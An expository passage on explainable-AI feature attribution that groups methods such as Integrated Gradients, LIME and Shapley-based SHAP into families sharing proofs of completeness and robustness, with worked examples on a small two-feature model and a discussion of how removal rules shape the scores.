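# Grouping feature attribution methods into families for shared proofs of faithfulness and robustness

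## What feature attribution is and what it means to group methods

A feature attribution method explains a single prediction of a machine learning model by giving each input feature (a pixel, a word, a patient's age) a numerical score for its part in the output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, illustrate the idea with a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. Sneezing and headache get positive scores, and the absence of fatigue gets a negative one. A doctor can check these scores against medical knowledge before acting on the prediction. For images, researchers usually draw the scores as a heatmap, called a saliency map, over the picture.

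Feature attribution methods score only the model's inputs. Related methods score the training examples or the model's internal parts. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that all three kinds share their core techniques.

Researchers have proposed dozens of feature attribution methods, based on calculus, game theory, regression, or covering up part of an image. At first they proved the properties of these methods one at a time, or not at all. Later, researchers began to write many methods as special cases of one formula, or to collect all the methods that satisfy the same axioms, so that a single proof covers a whole family. Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) survey this work in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* and report that theoretical studies now typically address families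 rather than single methods. The two properties that matter most here are faithfulness, roughly whether the scores match what the model does, and robustness, whether the scores stay about the same when the input or the model changes slightly.

### Baselines and absent features

A model $f$ takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ with $d$ features and returns one number $f(x)$, which for a classifier is the score of one class. An attribution method returns a vector $\phi(f,x)$ with one score $\phi_i$ per feature.

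Most methods compare the prediction with a baseline $b$, which is a reference input such as an all-black image, or sometimes a whole distribution of inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without the cause. The baseline represents the absence of the cause.

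Many methods go further and need the model's output when only some of the features are present. Write $S$ for the set of features kept and $\bar S$ for the rest. The value function $v(S)$ is the output with only $S$ present. Since most models cannot run on half an input, something has to stand in for the missing values, and the choice of stand-in is the removal rule. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, write the three common rules as one average:

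$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right]$$

where the missing values $X_{\bar S}$ come from a distribution $q$. The rules differ only in $q$:

- Baseline removal always plugs in the baseline values, so $v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S})$.
- Marginal removal draws the missing values from the data while ignoring the features kept, so $q = p(x_{\bar S})$.
- Conditional removal draws them from the data given the features kept, so $q = p(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S)$.

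A small model shows how far apart these can land. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + 2x_1^2x_2$$

at the input $x = (2, 1)$, where the output is $6 + 8 = 14$. Remove $x_2$. With a baseline of zero, $v(\{1\}) = f(2,0) = 6$. Now suppose that $x_2$ is 0 in half of the data and 1 in the other half. Marginal removal then averages 6 and 14 and gives 10. Suppose further that $x_2$ happens to be 1 whenever $x_1$ is 2. Conditional removal gives 14, and removing $x_2$ has made no difference at all.

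Researchers disagree about which rule to prefer. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, argue that only conditional removal is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Janzing and colleagues prefer the marginal rule because the conditional one mixes up association and causation, while Aas and colleagues object that marginal removal runs the model on inputs that the data never contain. Sarpong and Commey (2026) recount this dispute in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and treat the rules as serving different purposes. On their view, the marginal rule describes what happens if someone forces a feature to another value, and the conditional rule describes what to expect after observing that value. The conditional rule is also much harder to estimate, which is one reason common software defaults to the marginal rule.

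### Seven methods and where they came from

The gradient, $\phi_i = \partial f(x)/\partial x_i$, is the oldest score and takes the least computation. It measures the rate at which the output changes as feature $i$ changes. According to *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017), Simonyan and colleagues ranked the pixels of an image by importance for a class by approximating the network near the image with a linear function and using its weights.

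Gradient × input multiplies that rate by the feature's value:

$$\phi_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The motive comes from linear models, where practitioners routinely inspect coefficient times value, because those products are exactly what the model adds up.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

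In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) noticed that gradient maps look speckled and conjectured that the derivative fluctuates sharply with changes in the input too small for a person to see.

Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, adds up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(b+\alpha(x-b))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

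Integrated gradients was a response to saturation, where a network's output stops changing as an input changes. This can happen in the many networks that contain ReLUs, units that compute $\max(0, t)$. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is therefore zero, even though $x$ is responsible for the whole output.

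The other three methods need no derivatives. Occlusion removes one feature and records the drop:

$$\phi_i = v(N) - v(N\setminus\{i\})$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), slid a grey square over photographs to find out whether a classifier was locating the object or just using the scene around it.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, switches random subsets of features off, runs the model on each altered input $z$, and fits a simple model $g$ to the results. Each $z$ has a mask $z'$ of ones and zeros for the features present and absent. The fit minimises

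$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\left(f(z)-g(z')\right)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

so altered inputs close to $x$ weigh more, and $\Omega$ penalises a complicated $g$. With a linear $g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z'_i$, the coefficients are the scores. The authors wanted something that works on any classifier and helps a person decide whether to trust its prediction.

Last comes the Shapley value, which dates from 1953 and began as a way to divide the joint winnings of a cooperative game among the players:

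$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

The weights have a simple interpretation. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the output when $i$ is added, taken over all orders of adding the features one at a time. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the widely used SHAP method on this value in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They wanted to clarify how existing methods relate and when to prefer one over another.

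### The seven methods on one small model

The model $f = 3x_1 + 2x_1^2x_2$ at $(2,1)$, with a baseline of zero, is small enough to work through every method by hand.

The partial derivatives are $3 + 4x_1x_2$ and $2x_1^2$, so the gradient is $(11, 8)$, and multiplying by the input gives $(22, 8)$. SmoothGrad with many samples gives $(11,\ 8 + 2\sigma^2)$, because the noise averages out in the first derivative but raises the average of $x_1^2$ in the second by $\sigma^2$.

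Occlusion and the Shapley value can be computed from the four values of $v$. The output is 0 with neither feature present, 6 with $x_1$ alone, 0 with $x_2$ alone, and 14 with both. Occlusion gives $14 - 0 = 14$ for $x_1$ and $14 - 6 = 8$ for $x_2$. The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. When $x_1$ is added first, it contributes 6 and $x_2$ then contributes 8, while in the other order $x_2$ contributes 0 and $x_1$ then contributes 14. The averages are $(10, 4)$.

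Integrated Gradients follows the line $(2\alpha, \alpha)$. The partial derivative with respect to $x_1$ along this line is $3 + 8\alpha^2$, which integrates to $17/3$, and multiplying by $x_1 - b_1 = 2$ gives $34/3 \approx 11.33$. The partial derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $8\alpha^2$, which integrates to $8/3 \approx 2.67$.

LIME's scores depend on its settings. Suppose we fit $g$ to all four masks without a penalty, and give weight 1 to the full input, $w$ to each mask with one feature missing, and $w^2$ to the empty one. The exponential kernel produces these weights if the squared distance counts the missing features. The scores are then $6 + \frac{8}{1+w}$ and $\frac{8}{1+w}$. At $w = 1/3$ they are $(12, 6)$. At $w = 1$, where all masks count equally, LIME reproduces the Shapley values $(10, 4)$, and as $w$ shrinks towards zero it approaches the occlusion scores $(14, 8)$. On this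 model, varying $w$ therefore connects three methods that were developed separately.

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 11 | 8 | 19 |
| SmoothGrad ($\sigma = 0.5$) | 11 | 8.5 | 19.5 |
| Gradient × input | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| Occlusion | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| LIME ($w = 1/3$) | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Shapley value | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 11.33 | 2.67 | 14 |

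Only the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients produce scores that sum to 14, the prediction minus the baseline prediction. This property is called completeness, or efficiency in game theory. The gradient wasn't designed to have it, since its entries are rates of change. All seven methods score $x_1$ above $x_2$, but by very different margins. The score of $x_1$ is about 1.4 times that of $x_2$ under the gradient and 4.25 times under Integrated Gradients. Later measurements confirm that the methods also disagree on real models.

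### What faithfulness and robustness mean, and why no answer key exists

Deng and colleagues ask of faithfulness whether the scores reflect the actual contribution of the inputs to the model's decision. Proofs need a more precise definition, and several are in use. Ribeiro and colleagues require local fidelity, meaning that the simple model $g$ behaves like $f$ near the input. Another definition is completeness, and a third, usually called dummy, requires a score of zero for any feature that has no effect on the function. A method can satisfy one definition and fail another. Occlusion satisfies dummy because it gives an unused feature exactly zero, but it fails completeness because its scores above add up to 8 more than the output. Any claim that a method is "faithful" therefore needs to specify the definition.

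Robustness is easier to define. Lin and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Input robustness means that the distance between $\phi(f,x)$ and $\phi(f,\tilde x)$ stays small when $\tilde x$ is close to $x$. Model robustness means that the distance between $\phi(f,x)$ and $\phi(\tilde f,x)$ stays small when the models $f$ and $\tilde f$ are close. In the small example, moving $x_1$ from 2 to 2.1 moves the Shapley values from $(10, 4)$ to $(10.71, 4.41)$, a shift of about 0.82, or 8.2 times the change in the input. A robustness theorem bounds that ratio for all pairs of inputs. Such theorems address a practical problem. Ghorbani and colleagues had found that barely visible changes to an image could alter the scores substantially without changing the prediction. Robustness alone is easy to achieve, since a method that gave every feature a score of 1 on every input would be perfectly robust, but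 it would explain nothing.

Faithfulness cannot be checked against true scores, because none exist. The output 14 is the sum of $3x_1 = 6$, which belongs to $x_1$, and $2x_1^2x_2 = 8$, which vanishes if either feature is zero. The 8 is an interaction effect, a part of the output that appears only when both features are present. $f$ does not determine how to divide it between them, and methods differ. Occlusion credits all 8 to each feature, the Shapley value gives each feature half, and Integrated Gradients splits it two to one in favour of $x_1$, which is squared in that term.

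For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller value, which determines the output, while the Shapley value gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

The baseline matters just as much. Moving it from $(0,0)$ to $(2,0)$ in the small example changes the Integrated Gradients attributions from $(11.33, 2.67)$ to $(0, 8)$, since only $x_2$ now differs from the baseline. Sarpong and Commey show the same effect with the function $x_1x_2$ and conclude that both attributions are valid relative to their baselines. In their view, no attribution method is free of assumptions.

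Experiments do not easily solve this problem. A popular test alters the pixels with the highest scores and measures how far the class score drops, but the drop may occur only because the altered picture looks like nothing in the training data. Another test measures how much of the total score falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object, but the surroundings can also affect the model's output. In one photograph of a butterfly, Integrated Gradients also highlighted the leaf. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of distinguished artefacts of altering the data from faults in the model or the attribution method. Researchers have also built synthetic data with known attributions, but a trained model need not rely on the features that the designers planted. Deng and colleagues find that none of these substitutes for the true scores is widely accepted as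 objective, and that different ones often lead to very different conclusions. This is the main argument for proofs. A theorem establishes which properties a method has on every model that meets its conditions, although it cannot identify the true scores either.

### A proof for one method

The completeness of Integrated Gradients takes a few lines. Let $\gamma(\alpha) = b + \alpha(x-b)$ be the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to the input, and let $h(\alpha) = f(\gamma(\alpha))$ be the output there, so that $h(0) = f(b)$ and $h(1) = f(x)$. By the chain rule,

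$$h'(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-b_i)\,\frac{\partial f(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The fundamental theorem of calculus turns the left side into $h(1) - h(0)$, and each term on the right becomes one feature's score:

$$f(x)-f(b) = \sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathrm{IG}_i$$

In the small example, $h(\alpha) = 6\alpha + 8\alpha^3$, which rises from 0 to 14. The argument requires $f$ to be continuous and to have derivatives along the line, except possibly at isolated kinks like those ReLUs produce.

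As it stands, the proof covers one method. The Shapley value is also complete, but the usual proof is different. In any order of arrival, the successive changes add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, so their averages over all orders do too. Working method by method means writing a separate proof of each property for every method.

But the proof for Integrated Gradients never used the fact that the line is straight. Let $\gamma$ be any smooth path from $b$ to $x$, and define

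$$\phi_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1\frac{\partial f(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

The same three steps prove that every method of this form is complete. Sundararajan and colleagues call these path methods. The proof also covers the Shapley value with baseline removal, because it averages over paths that change one feature at a time. In the small example, raising $x_1$ first gives $(6, 8)$, raising $x_2$ first gives $(14, 0)$, and the average is $(10, 4)$.

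### Two ways to form a family

Path methods are a family in the most common sense, because they share a formula with an adjustable part, the path. Covert and colleagues give the broadest example, describing 26 explanation methods by three choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to examine (such as its prediction or its loss), and how to summarise the results for each feature. Occlusion, LIME for images and SHAP all examine the prediction but differ in the other two choices. Occlusion sets features to zero and removes them one at a time. LIME replaces them with default values, such as grey pixels, and fits an additive model. SHAP uses marginal or conditional removal and the Shapley value. Because the three choices are independent, the framework also includes methods that nobody had tried, and Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 new combinations.

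A theorem about such a family holds however the adjustable parts are set. Lin and colleagues give a very short example. Any removal-based method of the kind they study uses only the model's outputs, so two models with the same output on every possible input must get the same scores. This property is called implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that it fails for DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass scores backwards through a network layer by layer. Their scores can change when the network is rewired, even if it still computes the same function.

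A method belongs to a formula family if some choice of settings in the formula reproduces it. Sometimes the fit is poor. LIME for tabular data replaces a removed value with a random different one, so the result still depends on the original value, and Covert and colleagues argue that the feature has not been fully removed. The grouping also depends on which formula a researcher chooses. Deng and colleagues sort the field into seven families with one equation each. Zhang and colleagues instead highlight a framework by Han and colleagues that treats eight methods, including occlusion, LIME and Integrated Gradients, as local approximations of the model that differ only in the neighbourhood and the measure of error. A method can therefore belong to several families, and different theorems then apply to it.

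The alternative is to start from axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes this approach as stipulating properties that limit what an attribution method can be. The family then consists of every method that satisfies those properties, whatever its formula, including methods not yet invented. A proof from axioms can be very short. For example, suppose a method is complete and gives unchanged features a score of zero. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and their predictions differ, that feature must get a nonzero score, because the scores have to add up to the difference in predictions.

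The stricter the list of axioms that defines a family of this kind, the more its methods have in common. Completeness alone would allow the scores $(100, -86)$ in the small example. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem of Friedman's that path methods are the only ones that satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, a zero score for unused variables, and linearity, meaning that a weighted sum of two models gets the weighted sum of their scores. They add that averages over several paths, including the Shapley value, also satisfy these axioms. The four axioms still allow $(100, -86)$, because a path that raises $x_2$ to 11.75, then raises $x_1$ to 2, then lowers $x_2$ to 1 produces exactly those scores. But Sundararajan and colleagues mean monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction between the baseline and the input. On such paths the score of $x_1$ in the small example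 lies between 6 and 14, which rules out $(100, -86)$ but allows both $(10, 4)$ and $(11.33, 2.67)$. A stricter list can leave a single method, as happens with the Shapley value once the value function is fixed.

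## Methods that score a feature by removing it

Researchers first grouped removal-based methods around the Shapley value, which they saw as the only method with the right properties. They then found that attributions also depend heavily on how features are removed.

### Six methods with one linear form

Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a small model, and they call a method an additive feature attribution method if this model has LIME's linear form, $g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z'_i$, where the mask $z'$ marks the features present. They place six existing methods in the class. LIME fits $g$ directly. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation divide the difference between the prediction and the output at a reference input among the features, so $\phi_0$ is the reference output. The other three methods use the Shapley formula. Shapley regression values retrain the model on every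 subset of the features. Shapley sampling values avoid retraining by averaging the original model over the training data, and sample terms of the formula. Quantitative Input Influence includes a nearly identical sampling scheme.

The linear form by itself rules out almost nothing, since any $d$ numbers can serve as coefficients. The useful restrictions come from three conditions:

- Local accuracy: $g$ returns exactly $f(x)$ when every feature is present. This is completeness, with $\phi_0$ as the baseline prediction.
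- Missingness: a feature that is already absent from the input gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score does not fall.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, for a given removal rule, only the Shapley value satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency. They conclude that methods not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency. For example, LIME violates local accuracy on the small model $f = 3x_1 + 2x_1^2x_2$ at $(2,1)$. With $w = 1/3$, its linear model $g$ has scores $(12, 6)$ and intercept $-4.5$, so $g$ returns 13.5 where $f$ returns 14.

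The theorem also led to a new way of computing Shapley values. LIME's authors chose their weights by intuition, and Lundberg and Lee asked which weights would make the same regression return the Shapley value. The answer is to drop the penalty and to give a mask with $|S|$ features present the weight

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

Masks that are nearly empty or nearly full count most. With ten features, a mask that keeps one or nine of them weighs 70 times as much as a mask that keeps five. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full mask, which forces $g$ to match the model exactly on both. On the small model with a zero baseline, this means $\phi_0 = 0$ and $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 14$. The two other masks have equal weights and outputs of 6 and 0, so the regression minimises

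$$(6-\phi_1)^2 + (0-\phi_2)^2 = (6-\phi_1)^2 + (14-\phi_1)^2$$

The minimum lies halfway between 6 and 14, at $\phi_1 = 10$, which leaves $\phi_2 = 4$. These are the Shapley values, and 6 and 14 are the two contributions of $x_1$ that the Shapley formula averages. The KernelSHAP method runs this regression on a sample of masks. Lundberg and Lee report that it reaches similar accuracy with fewer model runs than direct sampling.

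### Why there are many Shapley values

The theorem as first published had a gap because it left out symmetry, the condition that two features with identical contributions get identical scores. Young's 1985 result had required symmetry, but Lundberg and Lee argued that it was redundant in their setting. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gave a counterexample, a method that adds the features in one fixed order and scores each by the change it causes. This method meets all three of the theorem's conditions, but on $x_1x_2x_3$ with every feature equal to 1, it gives practically all the credit to the last feature, while the Shapley value gives each a third. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), a thesis, repairs the theorem by adding a restricted form of symmetry.

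A larger difficulty remains even with the repair, because the theorem takes the removal rule as given. Suppose the data for the small model contain just two kinds of rows in equal numbers, $(0,0)$ and $(2,1)$. The two features then always move together. The input is still $(2,1)$, and four removal rules give four different games:

| Removal rule | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | Shapley values |
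|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zero | 0 | 6 | 0 | 14 | (10, 4) |
| Marginal | 7 | 10 | 7 | 14 | (5, 2) |
| Product of marginals | 5 | 10 | 7 | 14 | (6, 3) |
| Conditional | 7 | 14 | 14 | 14 | (3.5, 3.5) |

Quantitative Input Influence uses the product of marginals, which draws each missing feature separately, whereas the ordinary marginal rule draws all the missing features from one data row. Each row of the table is the unique solution for its own $v$ and is complete relative to its own $v(\varnothing)$, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one row to another. Sundararajan and Najmi judge that such differences end up "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". Sarpong and Commey call the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based attribution.

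Lundberg and Lee use conditional removal to define SHAP values, which they then approximate. If the features are independent, the conditional average equals the marginal one. If the model is also linear, plugging in the average value of each missing feature gives the same result. Few models that people want explained meet both assumptions, so software that relies on these assumptions can return scores quite different from those in the definition.

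The scores also depend on which model output is being explained. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) compared Shapley values for the probability, the log-odds and the final yes-or-no decision of the same model. The three sets of values differed in the signs of some scores and in which feature mattered most.

Axioms that hold for $v$ can also fail for the model. Sundararajan and Najmi consider $f(x,y) = y^2$ at the input $(5,5)$, in data where the value 5 is rare and always occurs in both features at once. The average output is about 2.5, so the features share 22.5 units of credit. Under conditional removal, knowing that $x = 5$ implies that $y = 5$, so each feature gets 11.25, even though $x$ does not appear in the formula. The dummy axiom still holds for $v$, because $x$ changes $v$, but it fails for $f$, the function a user is likely to care about.

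They found the same behaviour in a 2019 experiment with records of 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model ignored seven of its ten features, yet conditional removal gave those seven nonzero scores, while baseline removal gave them zero. They estimated the conditional averages from the training rows that matched the input exactly, which causes a separate problem. When every value in the input is unique in the data, any single feature identifies the row, so whichever feature comes first gets all the credit. Averaging over all orders then gives every feature the same score, whatever the model does. Even a tiny amount of noise in the data can cause this. Averaging over similar rows helps, but the scores then depend on how similar the rows have to be.

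Sundararajan and Najmi also derive uniqueness results for the model itself instead of for $v$. They start from completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetry, and indifference to the units and zero point of a feature. If they also require that raising a feature never lowers its score when the model never decreases in that feature, only the Shapley value with baseline removal satisfies all the axioms. If they instead add proportionality, only Integrated Gradients does. Proportionality requires scores to be proportional to the feature values when the baseline is zero and the model depends only on the sum of the features. For $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(5,1)$, the output is 216, which Integrated Gradients splits 180 to 36, a ratio of five to one, and the Shapley value splits 170 to 46. These theorems do fix the removal rule, but a user still has to choose a baseline and one of the two additional axioms.

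### Three choices that describe 26 methods

Covert and colleagues make the removal rule an explicit choice, one of three that define a method. The first choice, the removal rule, turns the model $f$ into a function $F(x_S)$ that accepts any subset of the features. For a proper removal rule, $F(x_S)$ must not depend on the values removed and must equal $f(x)$ when nothing is missing. The second choice uses $F$ to assign each subset $S$ a number $u(S)$, such as the prediction itself or the negative of a loss. The third condenses the $2^d$ numbers $u(S)$ into an explanation.

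Five methods show how the choices combine. The examples all use the two-row data from above, with correct labels of 0 and 14.

Occlusion sets missing features to zero, looks at the prediction, and removes one feature at a time. Its scores are still $(14, 8)$.

RISE, a method for images, also sets removed features to zero and measures the change in output through the model's prediction. It keeps each feature with probability one half and scores a feature by the average output over the subsets that include it. For $x_1$ those outputs are 6 and 14, and for $x_2$ they are 0 and 14, so the scores are $(10, 7)$. A feature the model doesn't use can still get a high score, because RISE doesn't subtract the average output over the subsets that exclude the feature.

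KernelSHAP uses marginal removal, the prediction and the Shapley value, which gives $(5, 2)$.

LossSHAP, a variant of SHAP, uses conditional removal and replaces the prediction with the loss on the true label. With no features, the model's average prediction is 7, so the squared error against the label of 14 is 49. Either feature alone reduces the error to zero, so each feature's Shapley value is half of the improvement, 24.5.

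Feature ablation trains a new model without the feature and records how much the loss on the whole dataset rises. In these data, either feature alone determines the label, so removing one does not raise the loss of a well-trained model, and both features score zero.

| Method | Removal rule | Model behaviour | Summary rule | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | zeros | prediction | remove one feature | (14, 8) |
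| RISE | zeros | prediction | mean when included | (10, 7) |
| KernelSHAP | marginal | prediction | Shapley value | (5, 2) |
| LossSHAP | conditional | loss on one prediction | Shapley value | (24.5, 24.5) |
| Feature ablation | retrain | loss on the dataset | remove one feature | (0, 0) |

The scores in the last two rows are in units of squared error, and feature ablation describes a whole dataset instead of one prediction. Some of the disagreement therefore arises because the methods measure different things. Covert and colleagues also include methods that return a set of features without scores. Meaningful Perturbations, for example, searches for a small region of an image that lowers the class score when blurred. Covert and colleagues note that blurring does not fully remove the region's content, since a large object such as a mountain remains visible.

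Some of these methods are neighbours, meaning they differ in only one choice. Replacing the zeros in occlusion with conditional averages gives PredDiff, and replacing PredDiff's summary rule with the Shapley value gives SHAP. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* that SHAP, PredDiff and occlusion each have one neighbour that differs only in the removal rule, another that differs only in the behaviour explained, and a third that differs only in the summary rule.

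The summary rules can all be written as LIME's regression without its penalty, with different weights on the masks. If only the full mask and the masks with one feature missing have nonzero weight, the coefficients are the occlusion scores. If only the empty mask and the masks with a single feature do, the coefficients are the effects of adding each feature to the empty mask. Lundberg and Lee's weights give the Shapley value. Equal weights give the Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting and averages a feature's contribution over all subsets instead of all orders. The Banzhaf and Shapley values coincide for two features but can differ for three. For $x_1x_2x_3$ with every feature equal to 1 and a zero baseline, the Banzhaf value gives each feature one quarter, so the scores add up to three quarters of the output.

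One analysis then covers all four rules. Each satisfies symmetry, dummy and additivity with respect to $u$, but only the Shapley value is also complete. Covert and colleagues consider the Shapley value the most complete summary for this reason, but add that it takes more computation and can be hard for users to interpret. One user study found that people were less likely to understand SHAP charts than simpler explanations.

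### The case for conditional removal, and the case against

Covert and colleagues argue for the conditional rule by proposing to read $F(x_S)$ as an estimate of the probability of a label given only the features in $S$, just as a classifier's output $f(x)$ estimates the probability given all the features. By the laws of probability, the probability given only some features must be the average of the probabilities given all of them, weighted by how likely the values of the missing features are given the features in $S$. Conditional removal computes this average. For any distribution of the data, it is the only choice of $F$ that agrees with both the model and the laws of probability. A similar proof covers regression models, whose output estimates an average instead of a probability.

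In the two-row data, marginal removal gives inconsistent estimates. $F$ is 0 when $x_1 = 0$ and 10 when $x_1 = 2$. Each value occurs half the time, so the average is 5, but it should equal the estimate with no features, which is 7. Conditional removal gives 0 and 14, which average to 7. The product of marginals also passes this test, with 5 on both sides, but for an imaginary population in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent. Similarly, a fixed baseline is consistent with a population in which the missing features always take their baseline values. The argument for the conditional rule is therefore that an explanation should obey the laws of probability, and should do so for the real data.

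If the model is optimal, meaning that its outputs equal the true probabilities, conditional removal also gives the scores a meaning in information theory. The value $u(S)$ for a prediction is then the true probability of the label given $x_S$. If $u(S)$ is instead the negative log loss on the dataset, it equals the mutual information between the label and the features in $S$, up to a constant. Suppose the label is a fair coin flip and each of two features is a copy of it. Any nonempty set of features then carries one bit. The Shapley value gives each feature half a bit, while scoring each feature by adding it to the empty set gives it one bit, and scoring it by removing it from the full set gives it zero. Covert and colleagues concede that real models are rarely optimal, so these interpretations hold only approximately.

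The objection to conditional removal is that its scores can describe the data more than the model. The small model and the simpler model $7x_1$ agree on every row of the data, returning 0 at $(0,0)$ and 14 at $(2,1)$. Conditional removal gives both models the scores $(3.5, 3.5)$, even though $7x_1$ does not use $x_2$. Marginal removal distinguishes them, giving $(5, 2)$ for the first and $(7, 0)$ for the second. But it requires running the models on $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which never occur in the data and where training has not constrained the models' outputs.

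The dispute is therefore about what scores should be faithful to. If they should agree with the function that the model computes, conditional removal fails because it can credit a feature that the function ignores. Marginal removal mixes in outputs for cases that do not exist, so it fails if scores should agree with how predictions vary across real cases. Gevaert and Saeys (2024) call this the indirect influence debate in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* and argue that the right choice depends on how the scores will be used.

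Even within fairness auditing, different questions can call for different removal rules. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an auditor checking that a model ignores a protected attribute, who could wrongly conclude from conditional scores that the model uses it. Covert and colleagues instead recommend the conditional rule for finding hidden bias, because it can reveal that other features carry information about the protected attribute. Both recommendations seem right, since baseline or marginal removal is suited to testing whether the model uses a feature, and conditional removal to testing whether its predictions are associated with that feature.

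Another option is to fill in the missing features using a causal model of the data. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists this as one of three common rules and calls it "interventional", but Sarpong and Commey use that word for the marginal rule. The two rules agree only if setting the kept features has no effect on the missing ones. For instance, if education influences income, only the causal rule adjusts a person's missing income to fit their education.

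### Eighty combinations in practice

In experiments from 2020 and 2021, Covert and colleagues tested how much the choices matter by implementing 80 combinations, 68 of them new. For conditional removal, they mostly used a surrogate, a second model trained to reproduce the original model's outputs when some features are hidden.

One experiment compared 30 methods on a tree-based model that used 12 features from census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The methods were scored on the same 256 people. Replacing missing features with default or uniformly random values gave very different scores from the other removal rules. The marginal rule and the product of marginals gave nearly identical scores, which suggests that dependence between the features mattered little here. Among the summary rules, RISE's, which averages the model's output over subsets that include the feature,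 gave scores unlike the rest. The reference for conditional removal was a set of separate models, one trained on each subset of the features. The surrogate came closest to this reference on average, though it occasionally made large errors.

With images of handwritten digits they asked which of 25 methods was best, and found that the answer depended on the test. The deletion test removes the pixels with the highest scores first and measures how much the model's loss grows, so a higher number is better. But the test itself needs a removal rule. The scores below are averages over 100 digits for two methods that both use the Shapley value:

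| How the test hides pixels | Method that removes with zeros | Method that removes with a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Sets them to zero | 10.29 | 4.44 |
| Uses the surrogate | 0.47 | 3.15 |
| Uses a new model trained with missing pixels | 0.69 | 3.73 |

Each method scores best when the test hides pixels the same way the method does. The test in the last row uses a model trained with missing pixels, which also approximates conditional removal, so it isn't neutral between the methods. It measures the information in the pixels more than the behaviour of the original model. A good deletion score is therefore evidence of faithfulness only under the removal rule that the test uses. The Shapley value did well under each rule in these tests. Covert and colleagues attribute this to the Shapley value and the tests both using subsets of every size.

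The last experiment used gene measurements from 510 breast cancer patients. New models trained on the 1 to 20 top-ranked genes performed best overall when the genes were ranked using the surrogate with the Shapley value. This supports using conditional removal to choose informative features. In 2024, Gevaert and Saeys still considered how to choose a method objectively an open problem.

### Splitting the function into parts

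Gevaert and Saeys keep the three choices but restrict them to methods that return numbers, which allows sharper theorems. In their definition, a removal operator $P_T$ turns $f$ into a function that no longer depends on the features in $T$, and removing nothing leaves $f$ unchanged. When the explained behaviour is the prediction, a feature's score is a weighted sum of the results:

$$\phi_i(x) = \sum_{T}\alpha_T^i\,P_T(f)(x)$$

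The weights $\alpha_T^i$ are fixed in advance and do not depend on the model. For other behaviours, such as a loss, the formula applies another function to each $P_T(f)$.

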